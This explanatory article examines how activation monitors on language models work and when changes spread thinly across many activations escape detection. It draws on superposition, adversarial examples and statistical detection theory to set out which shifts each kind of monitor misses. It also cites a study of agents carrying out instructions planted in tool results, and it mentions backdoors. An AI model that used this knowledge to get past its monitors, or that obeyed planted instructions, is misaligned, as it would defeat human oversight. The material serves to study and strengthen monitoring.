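# Latent-space monitors and changes spread across many weak activations

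## What monitors read inside a language model, and what a thinly spread change is

A latent-space monitor is a detector that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text, rather than the text itself. Developers use these monitors to catch misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Safety researchers also want to use them for the harder task of catching a model that produces an ordinary-looking answer in an abnormal way. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a monitor that reuses them needs little extra computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that this takes six orders of magnitude less computation than having a medium-sized language model read the same conversation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe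 the research behind the monitors that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini.

A monitor can only react to a change it can distinguish from the model's normal activity. Some changes stand out in a single internal quantity, while others might shift thousands of quantities at once, each too slightly to notice. It is unclear how often monitors miss these spread-out changes.

### Activation vectors, directions and features

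A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of d numbers for each token. This list is called the activation vector, x, and its entries are called coordinates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open models, lists 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates for the 8-billion-parameter version, and 126 layers and 16,384 coordinates for the largest. A thousand-token conversation therefore produces about 131 million numbers in the smaller model. Many monitors read only a small fraction of these numbers. The probes of Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of the model, and those of McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of 80.

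Single coordinates often mean little, so researchers mostly talk about directions. A direction is a vector u of length 1. The dot product of u with the activation vector x, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how much of u is in x. If x = (3, 4) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which is the whole length of x. If u is (0.8, −0.6) instead, the dot product is zero.

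Directions matter because models seem to use them to store features, which are properties of the input such as "is written in French". In the picture used in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), every feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". This picture is probably incomplete. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reviews experiments in which language models arranged the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures.

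A space with d coordinates has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore store more features than it has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. Shi and colleagues give a small example: three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −½. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative ones to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel, x is zero, and no reader can distinguish this input from an empty one. Superposition works because most features are absent most of the time. It also causes interference between overlapping features, which Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs,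 They Are Superposition*, regard as a way for many small activations to add up to a large one.

### The kinds of monitor

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of x by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it measures x along a single direction. Training one requires labelled examples of what it should detect.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary entries are called latents, and a monitor built on an SAE measures the strengths of chosen latents. The sum never matches x exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error.

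An outlier detector uses a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally, as far as its developers know, and needs no examples of harm. It scores a new activation vector by its distance from the activations on those inputs. This is often the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the vector is from their mean, relative to how much they vary in each direction.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 research note by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that the approach makes no assumption about what triggers the odd behaviour. This is useful when nobody knows what to look for.

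*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that uses the model's weights instead of its activation vectors. The method disturbs the weights many times and checks whether the model's error on a new input rises and falls together with its error on trusted inputs. Weak agreement suggests that the model is processing the new input through a different mechanism, such as a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

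### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Every monitor produces a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Suppose ten normal inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 20, and five abnormal inputs score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. With a threshold of 9.5, the monitor flags all five abnormal inputs and one of the ten normal ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. A monitor's power, which many papers call recall, is the share of abnormal inputs it flags at a fixed false-positive rate. Here the power is 100%. To avoid any false alarms on these inputs, the operator must raise the threshold to 20, which reduces the power to zero.

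AUROC summarises a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, each abnormal input outscores nine of the ten normal ones, so AUROC is 0.9. A monitor with an AUROC this high can still catch no abnormal inputs at the strict threshold.

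Real monitors can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases at a low false-alarm rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested an activation monitor on an AI agent that had just read tool results containing planted instructions. The monitor predicted whether the agent would carry them out with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did. Gao had set 40 cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the exact zero deserves some caution. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate.

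Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report stronger results in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained a small recurrent network on a model's activations and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in the validation data. The network caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text.

A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as per reading or per task. Gao calculates that a 5% rate on each of ten independent readings flags 40% of harmless tasks. False positives accumulate in the same way when a monitor looks for small changes by checking thousands of quantities one by one.

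### What "thinly spread" means

When something in the input changes the activation vector from x to x + δ, a monitor receives only the sum, so it has to distinguish the shift δ from the ordinary variation of x. Taking the dot product of δ with each direction in a chosen list gives one entry per direction. The change is thinly spread *with respect to that list* if every entry is small compared with the normal variation of x in the same direction, but the total length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates) is not small. It is concentrated if one or a few entries account for most of the squared length.

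Whether a change is thinly spread depends on the list of coordinates used to describe it. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a shift of length 5 along the direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√4096 moves each coordinate by 5/64, or about 0.08. If the coordinates normally vary by about 1, nobody inspecting them one at a time would notice. No shift of length 5 can be spread more thinly over these coordinates, because the squares of the 4,096 entries must add up to 25. But if the axes are rotated so that the first one points along (1, 1, …, 1)/√4096, the same shift becomes (5, 0, 0, …, 0). A rotation leaves every length unchanged and only changes how the length is divided among the entries. Other choices of axes give other divisions, such as 64 entries of 0.625 and zeros elsewhere.

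Engineers perform this rotation on working models. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, wanted to store activations with only 4 bits per number, which is hard when a few coordinates are enormous. They multiplied the activation vectors by a randomised Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same size, and the large coordinates dissolved into the crowd. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, such a matrix turns a single entry of 5 into 4,096 entries of plus or minus 0.08. (Several large entries can partly pile up again in the same place, according to *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026).)

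The rotation leaves the model's output unchanged, apart from rounding. The normalisation step between layers divides x by its length, which a rotation preserves, and the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb the rotation and its inverse. This requires every matrix that touches this stream of activation vectors, from the input embedding to the output, to use the same rotation (*ARO*, 2026).

The rotated and unrotated models behave identically, but a shift spread thinly across the coordinates of one is concentrated in the other. So spreading a change thinly across the stored coordinates does not by itself make it harmless.

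Axes matter more in some parts of a model than in others. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the vectors passed between layers, where no axis is special, from the neurons inside a layer, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. "Weak in every neuron" is therefore more meaningful than "weak in every coordinate of x", though it still refers to one particular list of activations.

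Activations are also often described by their principal components or their SAE latents. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the trusted activations vary along them, so a shift can be faint in the leading components but obvious in one that normal inputs hardly use. An SAE's dictionary has many more entries than x has coordinates, and the entries overlap, so the squared strengths of the latents need not add up to the squared length of x. Training also discourages weak activity, because the usual objective, as written in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the total strength of the latents. Part of a shift may therefore not appear in any latent.

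### What has to be settled

Thin changes are a problem for monitors if they can alter the model's behaviour and monitors can't detect them at a tolerable false-positive rate. Whether a monitor can detect them may depend on what its designers know beforehand. Suppose the 4,096 coordinates vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Readings along the direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√4096 then also have a standard deviation of 1, so the shift of length 5 moves them by five standard deviations, which is easy to detect for someone who knows that direction. Someone checking coordinates one at a time would have to detect a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations in each.

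### Two ways of going unseen

A shift that is small in everything a monitor reads is different from one that is large in something it does not read, though the two are easily confused. A monitor that checks only the first 2,048 of those coordinates, and raises an alarm when any one of them looks unusual, misses the shift along (1, 1, …, 1)/√4096 because it is small in each coordinate. It also misses a shift of 5 in coordinate 3,000, which is entirely in one coordinate that the monitor does not check.

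The two shifts need different fixes. Extending the check to all 4,096 coordinates exposes the shift in coordinate 3,000 but not the spread one. The original 2,048 readings already contain evidence of the spread shift, but checking them separately misses it. Adding them together reveals it, because the total moves by 160 against a normal standard deviation of about 45. Plain addition works here only because every coordinate moves in the same direction. If some moved up and others down in an unknown pattern, their contributions would largely cancel. No way of combining the 2,048 readings can reveal the shift in coordinate 3,000, because they contain no trace of it.

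Parts of the activation vector that a monitor doesn't read can also affect the model's behavior. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which deleting the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders, the part that no latent accounts for, severely disrupted the model. A monitor can also miss harmful requests when it reads a relevant latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) warns that a latent that seems to detect harmful requests may respond to only some of them. The missed requests could strongly activate other latents that nobody chose to monitor.

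A linear probe reads one direction out of thousands, so any shift perpendicular to that direction leaves its score unchanged, however large or concentrated the shift is. A miss by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that thin changes are hard to detect. A miss by an outlier detector that covers every direction of the same activation vector is much stronger evidence, because the detector covers the shift's direction, whatever it is.

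## How many small changes add up to one large effect

Later layers of a language model use the activation vector x mainly through dot products. Each layer starts by computing w·x for every row w of a weight matrix. (Normalisation rescales x first, which changes the size of the result but not the argument.) When a change in the input moves x to x + δ, w·x changes by w·δ, a sum of d small products. A change spread thinly across many activations can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on how far the products agree in sign.

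### Agreement in sign

In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a direction w whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64 has length 1. Suppose every coordinate moves by 0.05, up where w is positive and down where it is negative. Multiplying each move by the matching entry of w gives 0.05/64, or about 0.0008, and these products add up to 3.2. If a coin toss decides the sign of each move instead, the products mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.05 in size, the same as the move in a single coordinate. Both shifts have length 3.2 and look equally faint to anyone checking how far each coordinate moved, but their effects along w typically differ by a factor of about 64, the square root of 4,096.

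The signs don't all have to match w. If 55% match and 45% don't, the reading moves by 0.32, which is a tenth of the shift from perfect agreement but still about six times the typical shift from random signs. The gap between perfect agreement and random signs grows with the number of coordinates. With 16,384 coordinates, as in the largest Llama 3 model, perfect agreement moves the reading by 6.4, while random signs still typically move it by about 0.05.

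The direction w also has to be spread across many coordinates. If all its weight is in one coordinate, the same shift moves the reading by only 0.05, because changes in the other 4,095 coordinates don't affect it. If the entries of w vary in size as if drawn from a bell curve, a shift whose signs all match those of w moves the reading by about 2.6.

Small changes across many activations are not abnormal in themselves. Any feature whose direction is spread over thousands of coordinates shifts each one slightly, in a fixed pattern of signs, and later layers recover the feature by adding up the shifts with matching signs. Those layers' weights store the signs, but a monitor's designers may not know them.

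The arithmetic is older than today's language models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used it to account for adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network misclassifies them. In a linear classifier, the largest change to any one pixel can stay fixed while the change in the output grows in proportion to the number of pixels, provided that the weights keep the same average size. (In the example above w always has length 1, so its entries shrink as coordinates are added and the growth is slower. The ratio between agreeing and random signs is the same.)

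This explanation assumes that the network behaves linearly all the way from the original image to the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on networks that divide their input space into regions, with an exactly linear output inside each. The altered images lay in different regions from the originals, and the path towards them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This is evidence against treating the whole network as a single sum. It doesn't affect the sum inside one layer, which is a dot product and therefore linear.

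### Interference between overlapping features

A change can also be spread over features rather than coordinates, and superposition lets such changes add up. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues studied a small network that compresses a list of features into a narrower hidden layer and is trained to recover them. If every feature has its own perpendicular direction, the recovered value of the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights become something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where each small ε comes from the overlap between the first feature's direction and another's.

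The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active. The network can learn a negative bias, a constant that lowers each reading before negative values are set to zero, which removes weak interference. Gorton and Lewis describe how this protection can fail. A feature that is active at a small strength δᵢ and overlaps a target feature by εᵢ adds δᵢεᵢ to the target's reading. These contributions sum to Σ δᵢεᵢ, which exceeds the bias if enough of them share a sign.

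Suppose fifty features each overlap the target by 0.2, and the bias is −0.3. One feature active at full strength, 1, adds 0.2 to the target's reading. The bias lowers this to −0.1, which the network sets to zero. If all fifty are instead active at strength 0.04, each adds only 0.008, but together they add 0.4. The bias lowers this to 0.1, and the network proceeds as if the target feature were weakly present. This combined change has a length of 0.28 in the space of features, less than a third of the length of the single activation that had no effect.

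In this example, the shift is small in each of the fifty features but adds up to a reading of 0.4 along the target feature's direction. A linear probe trained on that direction would detect the combined shift, just as the next layer does, but could not distinguish it from a real occurrence of the target feature. A monitor that checked only the fifty contributing features, one at a time, would have a much weaker signal to detect.

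Gorton and Lewis also expect the effect to compound across layers, because spurious activations at one layer become inputs to the next, where they can interfere again. This may explain how a mechanism that is linear within a layer produces the nonlinear behaviour the 2019 study found across whole networks, but nobody has traced it through a large model.

### Tests in toy models

Elhage and colleagues measured how much they could disrupt their small networks by changing an input by one-tenth of the average input's length. The damage more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per hidden unit. They were hesitant to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are good theories that don't involve it.

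Gorton and Lewis studied this question in networks that store 100 features in 20 hidden units. They controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. When features are rarer, a network packs more of them into the same 20 units. They trained 30 networks, with features that were always present at one extreme and present a tenth of the time at the other. Vulnerability rose with superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the kind of altered input that Elhage and colleagues had used.

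Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with rare features look *less* vulnerable, so it can't explain the trend. The one exception to the trend was a dip in vulnerability where networks stored their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but it probably occurs because each feature overlaps only one other, so there are few contributions to add up.

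They then made networks more robust to see how this changed their features. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from a mixture of ordinary inputs and inputs altered to cause errors. This lowered the number of features per hidden unit at a given sparsity. The average overlap between different features was about twice as high in the networks without this training. In those networks, altered inputs activated many interfering features at once, while ordinary inputs activated few. In the robust networks, both kinds of input activated few.

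The robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the pattern of overlaps probably matters as well as the amount. Removing superposition altogether is also hard. To do it with adversarial training, Elhage and colleagues needed alterations 80% as long as the input.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the adversarial-training result and looked for its cause. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were strong and 70 were weak, with a thirtyfold difference in amplitude. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. On this account, adversarial training lowers superposition because the network drops features that small changes can easily overwrite. The thirtyfold gap makes the result less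 surprising, since an error in a weak feature adds much less to the network's loss than an error in a strong one.

Showing that vulnerability and superposition rise together is weaker than showing that harmful changes follow the overlaps. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the stronger claim. They built small classifiers with fewer hidden units than classes, so that the directions for different classes had to overlap. From those overlaps they calculated which small change should do the most damage, and compared it with the changes that a standard search actually found. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 hidden units, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, and random directions scored 0.00.)

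When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many hidden units as classes, the class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attempts to cause an error by altering an input succeeded. With two hidden units, accuracy on altered inputs fell from 98.7% to 11.1% as the number of classes rose from two to eight. Extra classes also give a classifier more ways to be wrong, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlapping directions. In a cleaner control, they held one class direction perpendicular to all the others during training, and successful changes between the remaining classes then didn't alter that class's inputs. Interference between class directions is clearly a cause of the errors in networks this small.

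### Evidence from image classifiers

The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to withstand alterations of different sizes. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so its superposition can't be measured exactly. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and used the reconstruction error as a substitute, reasoning that more densely packed features should be harder to separate. At a fixed number of active latents, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction errors.

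The ResNet18 experiment tests only one causal direction. In the toy networks, Gorton and Lewis could set the sparsity of the features and measure how vulnerability changed. They couldn't do this with ResNet18, because the features of real photographs are neither known nor adjustable, so they could only vary its robustness and measure the reconstruction error. The result suggests that making a network robust reduces its superposition. The explanation of adversarial examples requires that superposition makes networks vulnerable, which this experiment doesn't show.

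Even the direction they could test depends on the substitute measure. Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues reply that nobody has tested the possible confounders. One possible confounder is that robust networks ignore fine detail, which could make their activations simpler to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap.

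*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and got a different answer. It estimated the effective number of features in a layer from how evenly activity was distributed over a sparse autoencoder's latents. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this number everywhere. The number fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks but rose on two-class tasks, sometimes doubling. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while deep layers gained up to four times as many.

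Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how hard the task is for a network of a given size. Their count also has a weakness, since a network could use more features without harmful overlap between them. But the disagreement makes it hard to treat the ResNet18 result as settled, even in the one direction it tests.

Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer of an image classifier, where the class directions can be read from the weights without a sparse autoencoder. They put a narrow layer just before it and tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted the side effects of successful alterations. For example, an alteration that changes the classifier's answer from "truck" to "car" might also lower the score for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units for ten classes, but only 0.16 when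 it had ten units.

Yet the classifier with ten units was almost as easy to fool, with 13.8% accuracy on altered images against 11.5% for the one with two units. Removing most of the interference at the last layer barely helped, so the weakness must have had another source, which could be interference in earlier layers or something unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to create vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

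There is even less evidence for language models. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that deliberately changing one feature also affects others whose directions overlap with it, and that reducing the overlap makes such interventions more reliable. The paper leaves open whether reducing the overlap would also make a model harder to fool.

These experiments measured whether a network's output changed, and none included a monitor. An input can change the output through many small contributions and still look unusual in some quantity that a monitor computes. In the last stage of ResNet18, for example, images altered by the stronger of two methods activated 351 latents on average, compared with 126 for ordinary images, so counting active latents might have exposed many of them. The weaker method left the count almost unchanged, at 128. Such a count also omits activity too faint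 to pass the sparse autoencoder's threshold.

### Many small deviations or one large one

Small deviations can also line up by chance on normal inputs, and a monitor that adds up many readings will then raise false alarms. How often this happens, and what the individual readings look like when it does, depend on how those readings are distributed.

Suppose that m independent readings each follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their total is an unusually high value a. The probability density of a reading z is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so z²/2 can serve as an improbability score, with each extra point making the outcome about 2.7 times rarer. If the readings share the total equally, each is a/m and their combined score is m × (a/m)²/2 = a²/(2m). If a single reading supplies the whole total, the score is a²/2, which is m times as high. For ten readings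 with a total of 20, the scores are 20 and 200, so equal sharing is far more likely. Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much less rare, reverse the order. If the density falls off as 1/z⁴, the score of a large reading is 4 ln z (leaving out constants), and the same total scores about 28 when shared and 12 as a single jump. Frisch and Sornette (1997), in *Extreme deviations and applications*, derive the general rule for very large totals: the terms are nearly equal if the score curves upwards steeply enough as z grows, while with power-law tails one term dominates. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) calls the second pattern the principle of a single big jump, and shows that it can occur even without heavy tails. Finding out which case describes a real model's activations requires measurement.

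The answer may differ between lists of readings taken from the same model. The few very large coordinates that QuaRot disperses suggest that readings taken before its rotation have heavy tails, while readings taken afterwards should be closer to a bell curve. Real readings are also rarely independent, and correlated readings reach a high total more often than the formula predicts.

These probabilities don't apply to an input that somebody chose deliberately, because it isn't a random draw. But a limit on the total length of the shift favours spreading in the same way. A shift that adds up to *a* has length *a*/√*m* if it is spread equally over *m* readings, and length *a* if it is all in one reading.

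## How detection power depends on whether a change is concentrated or spread

One shift can be much easier to detect than another of the same length. Statisticians have worked out how much easier for a simplified problem that allows exact comparisons.

Suppose a monitor reads n coordinates. On a normal input, each reading is noise, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On an abnormal input, coordinate i reads μᵢ plus that noise, where the vector μ is an unknown shift. The monitor only has to detect whether μ is nonzero, which is easier than identifying which coordinates shifted.

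The running example here has 10,000 coordinates, a false-positive rate of 1% and a target of 90% power.

### Four ways to combine the readings

The simplest test raises an alarm if any coordinate is unusually large, whether positive or negative. With 10,000 coordinates and a total false-positive rate of 1%, each coordinate may cause a false alarm only about once in a million inputs. A normally distributed value falls more than 4.89 standard deviations from its mean about that often, so the alarm threshold is 4.89. If the whole shift is in one coordinate, its length must be about 4.89 + 1.28 = 6.17 standard deviations for the test to detect it nine times in ten, because noise lowers a reading by more than 1.28 standard deviations only one time in ten.

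The second test adds up the squares of all the readings. On normal inputs this sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 141, and it exceeds 10,332 one time in a hundred. A shift raises the average by its squared length, however that length is divided among the coordinates. A shift of length 6.17 therefore adds only 38 to a sum that normally varies by 141. To reach 90% power it has to add about 522, which takes a length of 22.8, or 0.228 per coordinate if the shift is evenly spread. (The Mahalanobis distance, squared, is a sum of squares of this kind, taken after rescaling.)

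If the designers know the shift's direction u, they can compute the dot product of u with the readings. The noise in this number still has a standard deviation of 1, and the shift moves its mean by the shift's full length. The threshold is 2.33, so 90% power requires a length of 2.33 + 1.28 = 3.61, regardless of how many coordinates there are or how the shift is spread across them. A linear probe is a test of this type, with the direction learned from examples.

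The fourth test, higher criticism, is meant for shifts that affect some coordinates but not most. It comes from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976, in which a psychologist runs 250 significance tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) extended this from the 5% level to a range of levels.

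To compute higher criticism, first convert each reading into a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a reading at least that extreme. Then sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₙ₎, and calculate

HC = max over i ≤ n/2 of √n · (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

Each term is the difference, in standard deviations, between the share of p-values at or below p₍ᵢ₎ and the share expected by chance. For example, if the 40th smallest of 10,000 p-values is 0.001, then 40 coordinates have p-values of 0.001 or less, when chance alone would produce about 10. The standard deviation of the chance count is about 3.16, so the term is (40 − 10)/3.16, or about 9.5.

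The smallest p-value is a problem for higher criticism at strict false-positive rates. Donoho and Jin show that, on normal inputs, the first term, which comes from the smallest p-value, exceeds a large value t with a probability of about 1/t², so it exceeds 10 about one time in a hundred. Simulations in their review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), also put the 1% threshold for the whole statistic at about 10. A coordinate value of 4.9 has a p-value of about one in a million, which makes the first term 9.9. At this false-positive rate, a single coordinate therefore triggers higher criticism at almost exactly the same value as it triggers the largest-coordinate test.

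Donoho and Jin therefore often recommend a modified version that leaves out p-values below 1/n. Its 1% threshold is only about 3.96, which makes it more sensitive to moderate excesses. But it can't detect a shift in a single coordinate, however large, because for p-values above 1/n, the i-th term is at most about i − 1. At least five coordinates have to be fairly extreme for the statistic to reach the threshold.

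### The length each test needs

The table shows how long a shift must be for each test to reach 90% power when the shift is divided equally among some of the 10,000 coordinates. Only the last test is given the signs. The figures for modified higher criticism are approximate upper limits, found by counting at the best single level. The full statistic should detect slightly shorter shifts.

| Coordinates shifted | Largest coordinate | Sum of squares | Modified higher criticism | Known direction |
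|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 22.8 | no length is enough | 3.6 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 22.8 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 28.9 | 22.8 | 24 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 22.8 | 31 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 139 | 22.8 | 30 | 3.6 |

The largest-coordinate test detects 90% of shifts of length 6.2 that are confined to one coordinate. When a shift of the same length is spread evenly, each coordinate moves by only 0.062, and the test's power falls to about 1%, which is its false-positive rate. The sum-of-squares test has a power of about 2% in both cases, while a test designed for the shift's exact direction has a power above 99.9% in both.

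The sum of squares needs a concentrated shift to be almost four times as long as the largest-coordinate test does. The largest-coordinate test has an even greater disadvantage when the shift is spread. At length 22.8, the sum of squares detects 90% of evenly spread shifts, while the largest-coordinate test detects 1.7%.

When the earlier shift of length 5 is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, a test that knows its direction has 99.6% power, and a sum-of-squares test has about 2%. If a shift of the same length is confined to one coordinate, a test based on the largest coordinate has about 62% power.

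An unknown shift spread across many coordinates is harder to detect when there are more of them. The shift length required for detection by the sum of squares grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of coordinates, n, from 18.4 with 4,096 coordinates to 25.8 with 16,384. If the shift is spread evenly, these lengths correspond to 0.29 per coordinate in the smaller model and 0.20 in the larger one. A shift in the larger model can therefore be longer in total but smaller in each coordinate, and still go undetected.

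### The detection boundary

The table covers only one value of n and four tests, so it doesn't show whether another test could do much better. Donoho and Jin, building on work by Yuri Ingster, answer this for very large n. In their model, a fraction n^(−β) of the coordinates shift, each by √(2r ln n). With 10,000 coordinates, β = ½ means that 100 of them shift, β = ¾ means 10, and β = 1 means one. The number r measures the strength of the shift. At r = 1, each of these coordinates shifts by √(2 ln n), or about 4.3, slightly more than the largest reading that noise usually produces.

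Counting how many coordinates exceed a level shows when detection is possible. Write the level as √(2q ln n). Noise puts about n^(1−q) coordinates above it, and this count varies by about n^((1−q)/2). If the level is higher than the shift, about n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) of the shifted coordinates exceed it too. For large n, this excess stands out if its exponent is larger than that of the variation:

1 − β − (√q − √r)² > (1 − q)/2.

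When r is at most ¼, the best choice is √q = 2√r, a level twice as high as the shift, and the condition becomes r > β − ½. Raising q above 1 doesn't help, because noise hardly ever reaches such levels and a higher level only loses shifted coordinates. So when r is above ¼, the best level is q = 1, and the condition becomes r > (1 − √(1 − β))². The two formulas give the same threshold, r = ¼, at β = ¾.

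Together they form the detection boundary. Below it, every test fails, even one designed for the exact values of β and r, meaning that its false-positive rate and miss rate add up to nearly 1. Higher criticism succeeds above the boundary without being given either value, because it tries all the levels. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) finds the same boundary for telling classes apart when only a few of many features are useful.

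The largest-coordinate test in effect always uses q = 1, so it needs r > (1 − √(1 − β))² at every β. For β ≥ ¾, this is the detection boundary, and no test can do better for large n. For β between ½ and ¾, higher criticism can detect weaker shifts than the largest-coordinate test can. At β = 0.6, for example, higher criticism needs r > 0.1, while the largest-coordinate test needs r > 0.135.

Donoho and Jin simulated a million coordinates and raised a thousand of them by 2.04. By chance, about 21,000 coordinates exceed 2.04, with a standard deviation of 143, and the shift adds about 480, or 3.4 standard deviations. Only about 23 exceed 4.08 by chance, with a standard deviation of 5, and the shift adds 21, or 4.3 standard deviations. The very largest values provide little evidence, since a test based on the largest coordinate, with a 1% false-positive rate, would detect this shift only about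 17% of the time. In the simulation, higher criticism gave clearly different values with and without the shift.

Higher criticism therefore has to try many levels, but some matter more than others. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) calculates the effect of leaving some out. Dropping the lenient levels slightly reduces power when β is between ½ and ¾. Dropping the strictest ones is much worse, because the test can no longer reliably detect the rarest shifts at any strength the theory covers.

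These results hold in the limit of very large n, and convergence can be extremely slow. At β = ½, the boundary is at r = 0, so in theory any positive r is enough. For r = 0.05, Donoho and Jin calculated that the expected excess at the best level was 1.6 standard deviations with a million coordinates and 2.3 with ten billion. Both are below the large-n formula's typical value for higher criticism on pure noise. With 10,000 coordinates, the boundary correctly predicts which test does better in many cases, but it greatly underestimates the strength needed. For ten shifted coordinates, it gives 2.1 each, while the table's 12.9 corresponds to 4.1 each.

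### When many coordinates move

The boundary applies to β above ½, where fewer than √n coordinates move. An evenly spread shift has β = 0. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) studied the whole range and found that the sum of squares is essentially the best test for β up to ½. If S coordinates move by an amount A in either direction, the squared length of the shift is A²S. Every test becomes useless as A²S/√n approaches zero, and the sum of squares becomes reliable as this ratio grows. In the running example, √n is 100 and 90% power requires a squared length of about 522, so the ratio is about 5.2.

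This means that other tests designed without knowing the direction might somewhat lower the figure of 22.8 for an evenly spread shift, but none can change how it grows as n becomes large. The result assumes that the signs of the changes are unknown and could follow any pattern. If the designers know that every coordinate moves up by the same amount, they know the direction, and 3.6 is enough.

In simulations by Arias-Castro and colleagues with 10,000 coordinates, the sum of squares already beat the largest-coordinate test when 100 coordinates moved, as in the table. Higher criticism stayed competitive at every sparsity level they tried. They suggest running higher criticism and the sum of squares together to cover the full range of β, with a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false-positive rate unchanged.

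### When some coordinates move more than others

In Donoho and Jin's model, every shifted coordinate moves by the same amount. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, argue that the largest-coordinate test looks weak because of this assumption. In most applications some effects are larger than others, and the test needs only one large effect to detect the change.

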